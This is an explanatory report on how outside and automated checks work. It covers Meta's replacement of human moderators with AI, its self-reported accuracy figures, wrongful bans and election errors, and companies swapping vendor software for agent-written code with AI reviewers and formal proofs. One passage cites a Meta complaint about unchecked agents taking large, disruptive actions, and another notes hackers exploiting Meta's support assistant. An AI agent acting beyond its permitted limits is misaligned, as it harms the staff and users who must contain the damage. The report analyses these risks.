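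When a bank votes shares in companies that are also its clients, either mirror voting or pass-through voting would remove most of the conflict of interest, because the bank would no longer choose how to vote. But mirror voting adds no scrutiny of the company and gives more weight to the other shareholders who vote. Pass-through voting may not add much scrutiny either. In Vanguard's programme, which had 507,000 participants by July, investors with 38% of the money chose a policy of voting with the company's board.

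Managers that do vote must still make a reasonable effort to avoid relying on seriously inaccurate or incomplete information. That duty covers Proxy IQ, as it did ISS's reports. A manager that hires a proxy adviser should also review how the adviser handles its conflicts of interest. JPMorgan no longer needs to do this for its American research. It must still have procedures for its own conflicts, but it writes and applies those itself.

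SEC chairman Paul Atkins told lawyers in New York on December 3 that managers should rely less on any single source of voting advice, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026). He was talking about proxy advisers, but his advice also applies to a manager whose staff may read only their own company's research.

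## Meta's content moderation: from outside reviewers to AI systems

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is using AI systems to replace many of the people who decide what its users may post. Many of them worked for outside vendors. Many of Meta's mistakes have become public because people notice quickly when they lose an Instagram account, whereas an investor may never notice a badly chosen shareholder vote. It is much harder to tell how common these mistakes are, because the main figures on the new systems' accuracy come from Meta's own tests.

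Content moderation means enforcing a platform's rules on content such as threats, scams, nudity and hate speech. For years, software has done much of this work by scoring posts by how likely they are to break a rule. People handled many of the doubtful cases, along with posts that users reported and appeals against Meta's decisions. The new systems are taking over the work people did. They use large language models, which handle satire and slang better than the older software did.

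### Reviewers at outside vendors

Meta paid companies such as Accenture to supply reviewers (Bloomberg Law, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). Other large suppliers were Telus, which ran a site in Barcelona, and Sama in Kenya.

In 2019 the journalist Casey Newton described in The Verge how Cognizant, one of Meta's vendors, scored its reviewers in Phoenix, Arizona. A reviewer made about 1,500 decisions a week. Cognizant picked 50 or 60 of them at random for a second employee to judge, and Meta's own staff rechecked some of the second employee's judgments. Meta wanted the reviewers to be right 95% of the time, and the site usually fell short. Careful buyers check outsourced call centres in much the same way.

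This was a real contract check, but it measured agreement between the reviewer and the person who rechecked the decision. If both misread a rule, the decision counted as correct. Meta also kept changing its rules, so some disagreements came from confusion about the current version rather than carelessness.

Many reviewers fared badly under this arrangement. They watched killings and child abuse for low pay. In 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. Harrison Dupré (2026) notes in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that critics have called Sama's operation a "sweatshop". In Barcelona, Telus cut 2,062 jobs in 2025 after its contract with Meta ended. More than half of those workers had already begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination. A union calls the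 redundancies retaliation and is asking a court to cancel them, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026).

Ending these contracts may spare some people terrible work. It also removes witnesses, because much of what the public knows about how Meta applied its rules came from vendors' employees who sued or talked to reporters.

### A change planned over years that took months

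In May 2025, around the time of a report by WYSU (2025), an American public radio station, Meta was already saying that language models did better than people in some policy areas. Meta (2026) announced a larger change on March 19, 2026. It would introduce more advanced AI "over the next few years" and rely less on vendors, using the new systems only where they consistently did better than its existing methods. People would still play a key part in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts.

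Language models had replaced about half of human review requests by June, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta wanted AI to handle 90% of tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates that replacement of half the requests to 2025, so the change may have begun well before the announcement.

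The 90% target reported by the Financial Times covers tasks, and only for some types of content. Some headlines suggested a broader target, including Hutchinson's (2026) *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, which applied the figure to staff. In November journalists were still citing the June figure of half, so it is unclear how close Meta is to the target with less than a month to go.

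Meta first let some of its vendors' contracts expire. Then in May it cut about 8,000 of its own jobs, including some in its platform safety teams, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, reports that TikTok and Meta were laying off hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain while moving some of the human work to cheaper countries.

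People familiar with the plan told the Financial Times that it would save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta denies that this is the reason for the plan and says it wants better moderation.

Meta has brought more of the work in-house than Ostler could. Ostler's agent runs on a model that Ostler buys. Meta also began with an outside model, using Google's Gemini for moderation, but has since told staff to switch to Muse Spark, which it built itself. Meta therefore writes the rules, builds the model that applies them, tests the model and announces the results.

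The models learned partly from human reviewers' decisions on appeals. If the reviewers often misread Brazilian slang as a threat, the models may have learned to do the same. A test that treated the reviewers' decisions as correct would then count the models' mistakes as correct too.

### What the accuracy figures measured

Meta has published two main claims about how its new systems compare with people. The larger one, from March, covers only adult sexual solicitation. Meta said that in early tests the AI caught twice as much of this content as its review teams did, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. That is a big improvement if it holds up, but this category may be easy for software because people who sell sex online tend to reuse the same phrases and links. Meta did not publish similar comparisons for hate speech or satire.

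Meta claims more broadly that its AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average when enforcing the rules and find 10% more actual violations. In November, Meta attributed these figures to its "latest tests", but it had given the same numbers in June and July. Either the systems had not improved or Meta was still using the earlier results. The 60% and 13% figures cover different content, so the lower number doesn't mean that the AI got worse.

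Meta ran all of these tests. The public statements don't explain how many posts it used, what counted as a mistake or how it decided which answers were right. An average can also hide a serious problem. Suppose 90% of reviews are in English and the AI makes 20% fewer mistakes on those, but 50% more on the rest. If people had made mistakes equally often in every language, the AI's total would be

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87

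of the human total, or 13% fewer mistakes, even though everyone who posts in another language is worse off.

An AI system with a lower error rate than human reviewers can still make more mistakes if it removes more posts. Suppose human reviewers remove 100,000 posts a week and 10% of those posts broke no rule. The AI's rate, which is 13% lower, would be 8.7%.

| Who reviews | Posts removed | Share removed wrongly | Wrongful removals |
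|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 |
| AI, finding 10% more violations | 108,400 | 8.7% | 9,400 |
| AI, removing twice as many posts | 200,000 | 8.7% | 17,400 |

On Meta's own figures, wrongful removals would fall slightly if total removals stayed the same, but would rise if total removals grew by more than 15%, since 1 / 0.87 is about 1.15. That growth is plausible because a model can check far more posts than Meta could afford to pay people to review. Meta also says that the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while it previously covered around 80 languages.

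The result in the bottom row may be acceptable, because the AI also removes 182,600 posts that broke the rules, compared with 90,000 for human reviewers. Whether that is worth 7,400 more wrongful removals depends on what the posts were, since removing a joke by mistake does its author little harm, but a wrongful ban can close a business.

### Banned accounts

Camille Hanson and her husband taught English online from Portugal and had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 Meta flagged their accounts for deletion for alleged fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected her appeal and told her she could not ask for another review. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells her story from a New York Times report of July 21.

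The Times also reported on Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years. After hackers took over her accounts, Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but got the accounts back only after the Times intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

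Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the Times asked about. The cases are evidence that Meta's appeals process failed, but if Meta is right about the tools, they are not evidence against its language models. Meta has been cutting the staff who could have corrected the mistaken bans.

Meta introduced an AI support assistant in March to help users recover accounts and understand why Meta had removed their posts. Within about three months, hackers had used the assistant against 34,000 Instagram accounts.

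### Mistakes during elections

On October 17, 2026, the No Kings coalition held a national day of protest against President Trump and encouraged people to vote early. Its Instagram account went offline at about 1:30 p.m. for about 90 minutes, and the organisers could not post again until after 5 p.m., according to Legum (2026) in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*. Meta first blamed an unusually high rate of posting or sharing. The next day it said instead that somebody had used a Claude tool to read profiles and posts in rapid bursts, and that its automated protections had mistaken this for bot traffic. Meta apologised, as Torff (2026) reports in *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension*.

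In Brazil, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign complained to the electoral court on October 10 that Meta was favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, describes the evidence. Meta's translation tool had turned a comment calling Bolsonaro a future prisoner into one calling him the future president. The campaign also said that Meta had restricted sharing of some of Lula's posts. The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts were more restricted than Bolsonaro's.

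The court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Meta denied favouring anyone, blamed technical errors and promised 17 measures, including human review within two hours whenever its systems automatically restricted a presidential campaign's advertising account. Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that errors which differed between candidates did not look purely technical. But even random errors would rarely fall equally on two candidates, and Bolsonaro's campaign said that Meta had treated it unfairly too. To settle the matter, the court would need to know how many posts Meta restricted for each campaign and how many of those restrictions were wrong.

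Lula won the runoff on October 25. By early November the court had not decided whether to fine Meta, and federal prosecutors had filed a separate lawsuit over account restrictions. The publicity and the court's deadlines probably mattered more than the threatened fine, which was small for a company with yearly revenue of $201 billion, or $98,000 about every 15 seconds.

A Senate candidate in Florida also had a page taken down in the autumn, and Meta again blamed an error in its systems.

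Outsiders have also found cases where Meta failed to block content it should have. Before the Brazilian vote, Amnesty International submitted 15 advertisements containing election disinformation to Facebook, which failed to stop more than half of them. Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026) explains that the organization made sure none of them ran. Amnesty did not have to take Meta's word for the result, but the sample was very small. If eight advertisements got through, the true miss rate for such advertisements could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 79%. The test also included no human reviewers for comparison.

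| Error | Who found it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful account bans | The account holders, then the New York Times | Rodney recovered her accounts after the newspaper intervened |
| No Kings suspension | The organisers | Meta restored the account the same day and apologised |
| Restrictions on Lula's campaign | The campaign, with internal messages reported by Folha | Court orders and a lawsuit by prosecutors |
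| Florida candidate's page | The candidate | Meta blamed its systems |
| Disinformation advertisements approved | Amnesty International | Amnesty stopped them from running |

In each case, someone outside Meta made the error public. Well-known victims did better than ordinary ones. No Kings waited a few hours for a correction, while Rodney had to go to a newspaper.

These cases are also weaker evidence about language models than they appear from the headlines. According to Meta, bot detection caught No Kings, older tools banned the five accounts, and Lula's complaint was partly about a translation tool. Outsiders have no good way to check which system made a given decision.

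Counts of removals also don't show how often Meta makes mistakes. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that a monitoring group called Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The monthly rate rose about sixfold, but some of those accounts may have broken the rules, and more people may have learned to report takedowns to the group. LatAm Journalism Review's *Brazilian journalism group reports removals of social media profiles* (2026) says that Brazil's journalists' federation also complained in June that Meta was removing the profiles of independent news sites, but neither article gives a count of proven mistakes.

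### What employees and internal documents add

In a Guardian report of November 25, Meta employees called the change "a mess". Some moderation teams had lost around half their staff. One employee had tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found they no longer existed. Others said the AI missed nuance, especially outside English, and removed posts that broke no rule. It had also become harder to get a mistake corrected, even for users who knew somebody at Meta. Staff had made similar complaints to the Financial Times in June, when they also said Meta had too few measures of how well the models performed.

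These employees have seen the system from the inside, but they may fear for their jobs, and they gave no error rates. Meta rejected the criticism, repeated its figures of 13% and 10%, and said users could appeal. It called claims of political bias baseless.

A Reuters investigation of August 26 offers harder evidence, though it covers Meta's use of AI agents in general, not moderation. Reuters obtained documents on a plan to give agents much of the work of thousands of employees, with scenarios that cut some teams by up to 60%. According to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, Meta's own data showed that changes to the code of its internal platforms and infrastructure rose by 220% in a year, but changes that reached users as new or better features rose by only 36%. Major technical and security incidents rose by 40%, and staff spent 70% more time dealing with them.

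The increase in agents' work had produced a smaller increase in useful output and more incidents to fix. The documents don't prove that agents caused all of the extra incidents, although an internal post in April contained a complaint about large, disruptive actions by unchecked agents. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cancelled a second round of cuts hours before the first began in May.

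Meta confirmed that the plan existed and said it had never meant to cut 60% of the whole company. It declined to comment on the internal data or name the teams in those scenarios, according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*. It is therefore unclear whether those teams included moderation.

### Appeals and the Oversight Board

A user who thinks Meta has made a mistake can usually appeal, but Meta decides the appeal, so appeals are not an outside check. They can still correct many errors if the second review is independent of the first. Suppose that everyone in the earlier example appeals and that human reviewers fail to reverse half of the wrongful removals. Of the 10,000 posts wrongly removed by people, 5,000 would stay down. If an AI system hears the appeals and tends to repeat the first system's errors, it might fail to reverse three-quarters. Of the 9,400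 posts wrongly removed by the AI, about 7,100 would stay down. Meta's error rate on first decisions would be lower with AI, but more users would be left with a wrong decision after appeal.

Meta also created the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that began taking cases in 2020. Meta pays for the board through a trust, but it cannot dismiss members over a ruling and has agreed to obey the board's decisions on individual posts. These terms make the board more independent than most commissioned checks. However, Meta does not have to follow its wider recommendations, and the board can hear only a tiny fraction of the disputes.

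The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), issued on June 4, was the Board's first decision on a permanent account ban. It upheld the ban of an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had threatened a journalist. More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms. Most came from users who did not understand why Meta had banned them or thought the ban was wrong. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material when they had posted nothing like it.

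The Board has no authority to take those users' cases. Meta had referred this case itself and was likely to win it. But the file showed that Meta had failed to act in time on two posts that put a bullseye over the journalist's face, dealing with them only after she complained to employees she happened to know. The Board asked platforms to give detailed reasons for bans, disclose the role of automation, let users explain their appeals in writing and prioritize human review in borderline cases.

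Combs (2026) reported on October 20 that the Oversight Board had criticised Meta over both the No Kings and Brazilian cases (*Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*). Such criticism can embarrass the company, but it doesn't compensate a campaign that lost part of its audience in the last weeks before a vote.

### Stronger rights in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes duties on Meta that apply whether a vendor's employee or an AI model removes a post.

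Under the DSA, Meta must tell a user why it removed a post or suspended an account and whether it used automation. The user then has at least six months to complain to Meta free of charge. Meta may use AI to help handle the complaint, but qualified staff must supervise the decision, and automation alone may not make it. The automated rejection that Hanson described would be hard to reconcile with this rule if no qualified staff supervised it.

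A user who loses can sue or go to an outside dispute body that a national regulator has certified. The user pays a small fee or nothing, and the platform normally pays the rest. The body cannot force Meta to restore an account, but Meta must deal with the body in good faith.

Meta must also publish reports on the whole system twice a year, including indicators of its automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate for each EU language. Separate figures are more useful than a single average because they should show when a system works well in English but badly in Hungarian. But if Meta counts only the mistakes it admits on appeal, the figures will leave out mistakes that people never appealed and those where it wrongly rejected the appeal.

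An independent firm must also audit Meta's compliance every year. Meta chooses and pays the auditor, so this is a commissioned check. The DSA limits the risk that the auditor will favour Meta by restricting the other work it may do for the company, banning fees that depend on the result and requiring Meta to publish the report. The European Commission can also run its own investigations and fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide yearly revenue, or about $12 billion based on 2025 figures.

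In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not let users explain their appeals or supply evidence. A dispute body could consider such evidence in an individual case, but only a regulator can press Meta to change the appeal form for all users.

American users have much weaker rights. No federal law requires Meta to explain a ban or offer an appeal to an outside body. American courts usually dismiss lawsuits over removed posts and accounts, because the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about what to publish and a 1996 law known as Section 230 shields many moderation decisions.

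| After a wrongful ban | User in the EU | User in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the decision | Meta must give them | Meta's own policy decides |
| Appeal within Meta | Qualified staff must supervise it | Meta can automate it |
| Outside dispute body | Yes, but its decision is not binding | None with a legal right of access |
| Oversight Board | Cannot take a user's complaint about a ban | Cannot take a user's complaint about a ban |
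| Error rates and audits | The law requires both | The law requires neither |
| Court | Can enforce rights under the DSA | Lawsuits usually fail |

Hanson, in Portugal, could therefore take her ban to a dispute body even after Meta told her its decision was final. She would first have to know the body existed, and her business might lose months of income while she waited for a decision. Rodney, with a group in New York, had no such body to turn to. The Federal Trade Commission could receive her complaint, but it does not decide whether Meta should restore an individual's account.

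## Business software: replacing a vendor's product with code written by agents

MIPGlobal, a Calgary company that manages computer systems for other businesses, spent the first half of 2026 replacing software it rented with tools it built using AI agents. If one of these tools gets a figure wrong, probably nobody beyond MIPGlobal's staff and clients will ever see the error, whereas many of Meta's mistakes became known because the people they hurt complained in public.

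Sandy McGrath, the president of MIPGlobal, went through the company's software with his managers and asked whether an agent could do each product's job. Fairfield (2026), in *AI Coding Upends The MSP Software Model*, reports that the company first dropped some reporting products and ScalePad's Lifecycle Manager, which tracks the age and warranties of clients' equipment. McGrath also dropped the licences for Power BI, Microsoft's program for turning data into charts, and connected agents directly to the company's systems. By July MIPGlobal was saving about $1,200 a month, and McGrath thought it could be saving at least $5,000 a month by the end of the year.

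These are small sums. If an hour of staff time costs $100, twelve hours of maintenance a month would use up the whole $1,200.

### How far companies have gone

Other companies in the same business have made different choices. ITPartners+, in Michigan, has stopped buying new software subscriptions and took about two weeks to build its own tools for managing customers and projects. Enitech, in North Carolina, has replaced one product and expects to save $15,000 to $20,000 a year if it continues. Its president, Antwine Jackson, has no plans to replace security tools, because "if you're wrong in security, the cost can be catastrophic". Alpine Business Systems, in New Jersey, has spent a year building agents without replacing anything. Its agents pull information from products it already had, and it has bought more of those products.

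This fits Klotz's view that companies should now build simple tools, such as reporting dashboards, by default, but should usually keep buying regulated or critical systems. Klotz adds that a company without the skills to check what its agents produce should keep buying every type of software, however cheap building becomes.

Klotz also warns that writing software is the smaller part of its cost. By a common rule of thumb, running, maintaining and changing it takes 60% to 80% of the total. Suppose a tool costs $100,000 over its life, $30,000 to write and $70,000 to run, maintain and change. If agents cut the cost of writing it by 80% and the other costs by 20%, the total falls to $62,000. That saves 38%, less than half the 80% someone would expect if they looked only at how fast the agents wrote the code.

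There is little data on how common replacement is. Klotz cites a study of more than 129,000 public software projects on GitHub, of which 16% to 23% had adopted coding agents within months of the agents' release. But software vendors use coding agents too, so the adoption rate doesn't measure how many customers have left them. An index of software companies' shares fell by about 25% in the first quarter of 2026, but this reflects investors' fears rather than actual replacement. Klotz has no data on replacement and thinks a survey now would mostly catch early adopters. The companies that Fairfield interviewed are also early adopters, and they work with computers for a living, so they are poor evidence about companies in other industries, such as pump manufacturers.

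### What the subscription paid for besides code

In *AI Changed the Build vs. Buy Math* (2026), an episode of DevOps Paradox, a podcast about running software, Darin Pope gives the example of a $3 million renewal. The money bought support and the attention of people whose main business was that product, and Pope warns that doing the work in-house could cost 10% to 50% more. His co-host, Viktor Farcic, thinks the calculation has changed because 50 agents might now build in two months what once took ten people two years. The hosts say they have never seen a company check a year later whether cancelling had saved money.

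| What the vendor supplied | How it helped the customer | After the company builds its own tool |
|---|---|---|
| Security patches | The vendor watched for flaws, including those in open-source code it had borrowed, and fixed them | The company has to notice the flaw and fix it |
| Penetration tests | Hired specialists tried to break in, and customers could ask for a summary | The company can hire testers, but no customer of the tool will ask for the results |
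| SOC report | An accountant examined the vendor's controls | No accountant examines the tool unless the company arranges it |
| Indemnity | The vendor promised to cover certain losses, such as a patent claim over its software | The company bears them |
| Other customers | Thousands of users reported faults | Only the company's own staff use the tool |

According to Klotz, suppliers of AI coding tools disclaim responsibility for whether the code is correct or lawful. They therefore don't fill the gap in the fourth row.

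The vendor's other customers, who also report faults, may be the hardest loss to replace, because no company can hire them. Suppose a fault makes every customer's totals slightly wrong, and each customer has one chance in a thousand of noticing it in a given month. A vendor with 5,000 customers would hear about the fault from around five of them in the first month. A company that was the tool's only user would take about 83 years on average to notice it.

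In-house tools have advantages too. They can leave out features that nobody at the company uses, so there is less code that could contain faults. They are also less attractive targets for criminals, who can reach thousands of customers at once by breaking into a popular product. An employee who finds a mistake can have it fixed the same day instead of waiting for a vendor to prioritize it.

MIPGlobal is also a vendor. Its clients can dispute its bills, ask how it protects their data, or leave. If MIPGlobal relies on a home-made tool and advises a client to replace a server that has two years of warranty left, the client may object. But these contract checks cover what MIPGlobal sells, and they expose mistakes in its internal tools only when those mistakes show up in the service.

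### How a SOC report is made and used

To get a SOC report, a vendor describes its system and lists its controls, such as a rule that a second engineer must approve every change to the code. It then hires an accounting firm to examine them. A SOC 1 report covers controls that could affect customers' financial statements. A SOC 2 report covers security and, if the vendor chooses, other matters such as privacy and the system's availability. Either can be a Type 1 report, which covers the design of the controls on a single date, or a Type 2, which also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months to a year.

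The accountants test samples. If the vendor made 400 changes during the year, they might pick 25 and check whether each was approved. If 20 of the 400 had skipped approval, the sample would include none of them a little more than a quarter of the time.

The Type 2 report gives the accountants' opinion, describes their tests and lists the failures they found. It also lists what customers must do for the controls to work, such as telling the vendor when an employee with access leaves. Many reports don't cover the company that hosts the vendor's servers, so a careful customer asks for that company's report as well.

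A SOC report doesn't certify that the software gives right answers. A vendor can follow its approval process for every change and still approve a bad one. The vendor also chooses and pays the accountants who sign the report, as Gujarat's plants did with their auditors, although accountants risk their licences if they sign a false one.

The main advantage is that a vendor's customers share the cost of an examination. If it costs $60,000 and the vendor has 3,000 customers, each in effect pays $20. If MIPGlobal had its own tools examined in the same way, the cost would exceed four years of savings at the July rate.

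### Software that feeds a public company's accounts

Suppose Ostler were a listed American company and used a vendor's software to calculate how much revenue to record each month. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers to assess their company's controls over financial reporting every year. At larger listed companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

While Ostler rents the software, its managers and auditor can rely partly on the vendor's SOC 1 report. The auditor considers whether the vendor's accountants are competent and independent, whether the report covers the right system and what any failures mean for Ostler. If the period covered by the report ends in September and Ostler's financial year ends in December, the auditor must also check whether anything important changed in the last three months. Ostler and its auditor must still test Ostler's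 own part of the process, such as whether staff enter contracts correctly.

If Ostler's agents then write a replacement, there is no SOC report to rely on.

| Question | Rented software | Software that Ostler's agents wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Did somebody approve and test each code change? | The vendor's accountants test a sample | Ostler's managers test a sample, and so does the auditor |
| Who can alter the program or its data? | The SOC report covers the vendor's staff, and Ostler checks its own | Ostler and the auditor check all the people and agents with access |
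| Does the program calculate revenue correctly? | The SOC report may cover the calculation, and Ostler compares results with contracts | Ostler and the auditor test the calculation directly |
| Did Ostler enter the right contracts? | Ostler and the auditor test this | Ostler and the auditor test this |

Agents make some of these tests harder to pass. An auditor will usually want different people to write a change and release it, so that nobody can add a false calculation alone. If one agent writes, approves and releases the code, that separation is gone. Frequent changes also add to the audit work. American auditing standards let an auditor reuse some evidence from an earlier year's test of an automated calculation if the program hasn't changed and the controls around it are good. The auditor couldn't do this if an agent rewrote the calculation every month.

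Insourcing accounting software can therefore increase outside checking, because the auditor examines the system itself instead of another accountant's report on it. Ostler pays the auditor, but the law requires the audit and a public board inspects the larger audit firms. If managers find a serious weakness in the controls, they must tell investors. There is no comparable outside check when a company replaces the program that schedules its repairs.

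### Defects in agent-written code

Klotz cites a 2024 study by Tihanyi and colleagues, in which more than 62% of programs written by language models contained weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. In December 2025 CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, examined 470 changes to open-source software and found an average of 10.8 issues in those written with AI and 6.5 in the others. CodeRabbit has an interest in finding faults in AI's code, and it couldn't confirm that the changes it classed as human were written without AI. Both studies predate the current models, so their figures are probably too high for agents working today.

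Even if today's agents make fewer mistakes per change, a company whose agents make small improvements all day could end up with more defects in total. At Meta, major incidents rose more slowly than code changes, but staff still had more of them to deal with.

The person who orders software can miss a defect in it, as a case involving Lovable shows. Lovable is a service whose AI builds a whole application from a description. In March 2025, Matt Palmer, an engineer at the rival company Replit, examined a website made with Lovable and found that he could read other users' data by altering the requests his browser sent. He could do this because the database had no working rules about who could read which records. Palmer and a colleague then scanned 1,645 applications made with Lovable and found similar flaws in 170.

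The owners could easily have missed this, because someone who logs in to his own application and sees his own data has no reason to think anything is wrong. Lovable later added a security scan, but Palmer objected that it checked only whether access rules existed, not whether they worked.

A competitor's employee was able to find the fault because the applications were on the public internet. An internal tool at Ostler would be harder for criminals to reach, but an outsider like Palmer would not come across it.

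### Whether one AI system can check another

Since agents write code faster than people can read it, companies increasingly ask another AI system to review it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that this adds little when both models come from the same family and the reviewer sees only the code. The reviewer then checks the code against itself rather than against what it was supposed to do, and tends to miss the same errors as the model that wrote it.

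If an agent makes 50 faulty changes, an independent reviewer that misses 20% of them lets 10 through. A reviewer that uses a model similar to the agent's and misses 60% lets 30 through. The higher rate could arise if 25 of the faults come from a misunderstanding that the two models share, so that the reviewer misses all of those and 20% of the other 25.

| Reviewers | Shared misunderstandings missed (of 25) | Other faults missed (of 25) | Faulty changes released |
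|---|---|---|---|
| One independent reviewer | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| One similar model | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Two reviewers, independent of the author and each other | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two similar models | 25 | 1 | 26 |

Adding a second similar model barely helps. The company could also badly underestimate the miss rate. If it tested the similar model on faults that other people had made, it might measure 20% and expect 10 faulty changes to get through instead of 30.

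Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers more than 350 models, mostly answering multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. The correlation was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. This makes it harder for a company to choose a reviewer, because the best models are also the most likely to make the same mistakes. However, choosing the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question is different from overlooking the same fault in a program.

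*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewing more directly. An AI model, recorded as Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. Two separate reviews by that model together found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%). One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4, from a different developer, together found 85 (56.7%).

The second pair may have done better because GPT-5.4 was a better reviewer, not because it was a different model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. The two models also found many of the same errors. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their findings had been independent, about 24 errors would have appeared on both lists, but 35 did. Some errors may be easier for any reviewer to find.

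This is a small study by one author, and the data have problems. The records of Claude's reviews were not raw output, software matched the findings to the errors, and the headline result came from one of the better pairings. On code alone, Claude raised fewer false alarms than GPT-5.4 but found slightly fewer of the planted errors. The study could also make AI review look better than it is, because Claude planted the errors on purpose, so they weren't necessarily mistakes it would make without noticing. A model's own misunderstandings should be harder for it to catch.

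AI reviewers are much more impressive when they search code for security flaws. In open-source projects, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model flagged thousands of flaws that it rated high or critical. Anthropic reports that of the 1,752 assessed so far, nearly all by independent security firms, 90.6% were real and 62.4% were confirmed as high or critical. A search like this could replace a good part of the penetration testing a company loses when it drops its vendor. But the 90.6% measures only how often a reported flaw was real, and nobody knows how many flaws the model missed. People also wrote much of that code, so the result doesn't show how well a model finds flaws in code written by a similar model.

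Ostler could estimate the miss rate for its own software by asking an engineer to plant 50 realistic faults, counting how many the AI reviewer found, and keeping a record of real faults that turned up after release. The planted faults should include misreadings of Ostler's business rules, since a second model is most likely to share those mistakes. An AI reviewer from another developer is probably worth having too.

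### Tests and proofs

Some checks work without anyone having to trust the reviewer. In one experiment, an agent wrote tests for more than 100 popular Python packages, identifying properties that should always hold and searching for inputs that broke them. It found that a function in NumPy, a widely used package, sometimes returned negative numbers when drawing from a distribution with only positive values. Anyone can confirm the bug by running the function. Anthropic notes that the agent's proposed fix was wrong, and that people traced the fault to an unstable calculation and corrected it themselves.

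A company that replaces a vendor's product has an especially good way to test the new program, but only until the subscription ends. Ostler could run the old and new programs on last year's 10,000 invoices and compare the results. If they disagree on 40, somebody can look at those 40. Some of the errors will probably be the vendor's. The comparison won't catch mistakes that both programs make, and it can't test a tax rule that takes effect next year.

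Tests can cover only a tiny share of possible inputs. Even a four-byte input has about 4.3 billion possible values. A formal proof can cover every input, because it derives a statement about the program from a mathematical description of how the program runs. A small, separate program called a proof checker then verifies each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models are well suited to writing these proofs. It doesn't matter if a model hallucinates, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

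Formal proofs about software used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most programs, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In that project, published in October, Anthropic and its partner Theorem began with existing fuzz tests for 123 open-source libraries. These tests feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers turned each test into a claim that the compiled program would finish normally for every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and a checker called Rocq verified them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and covered 239 places where the tests fed data into the libraries.

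The proofs run to about 180 million lines, which nobody needs to read. Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the libexpat library that let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them. OpenNET, a Russian site about open-source software, reports these figures in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

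Agents can also write new software and prove it correct as they go. According to the blog kirancodes.me, ten agents built a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved it correct on their own. So a company that can say exactly what a program must do may soon be able to require a proof from its agents instead of a SOC report from its vendor. The proof would be better evidence about the code, since a SOC report doesn't cover whether every calculation is right.

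### What a proof leaves unproved

Anthropic's proofs cover programs that do one thing at a time on a simplified model of a Linux computer with a RISC-V processor. They don't cover faults that arise when a program runs several parts at once or loads other code as it runs, or when the hardware malfunctions. Most office computers and servers don't use RISC-V processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof for a complete program on x86, a far more common design that is also harder to model.

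Other projects are closing this gap quickly. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved security properties of the unmodified code behind the messaging app Signal, for the type of processor found in most phones. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The result still depends on people getting about 26,000 lines right, only 0.4% of the total. These lines describe the processor and state what the code must do.

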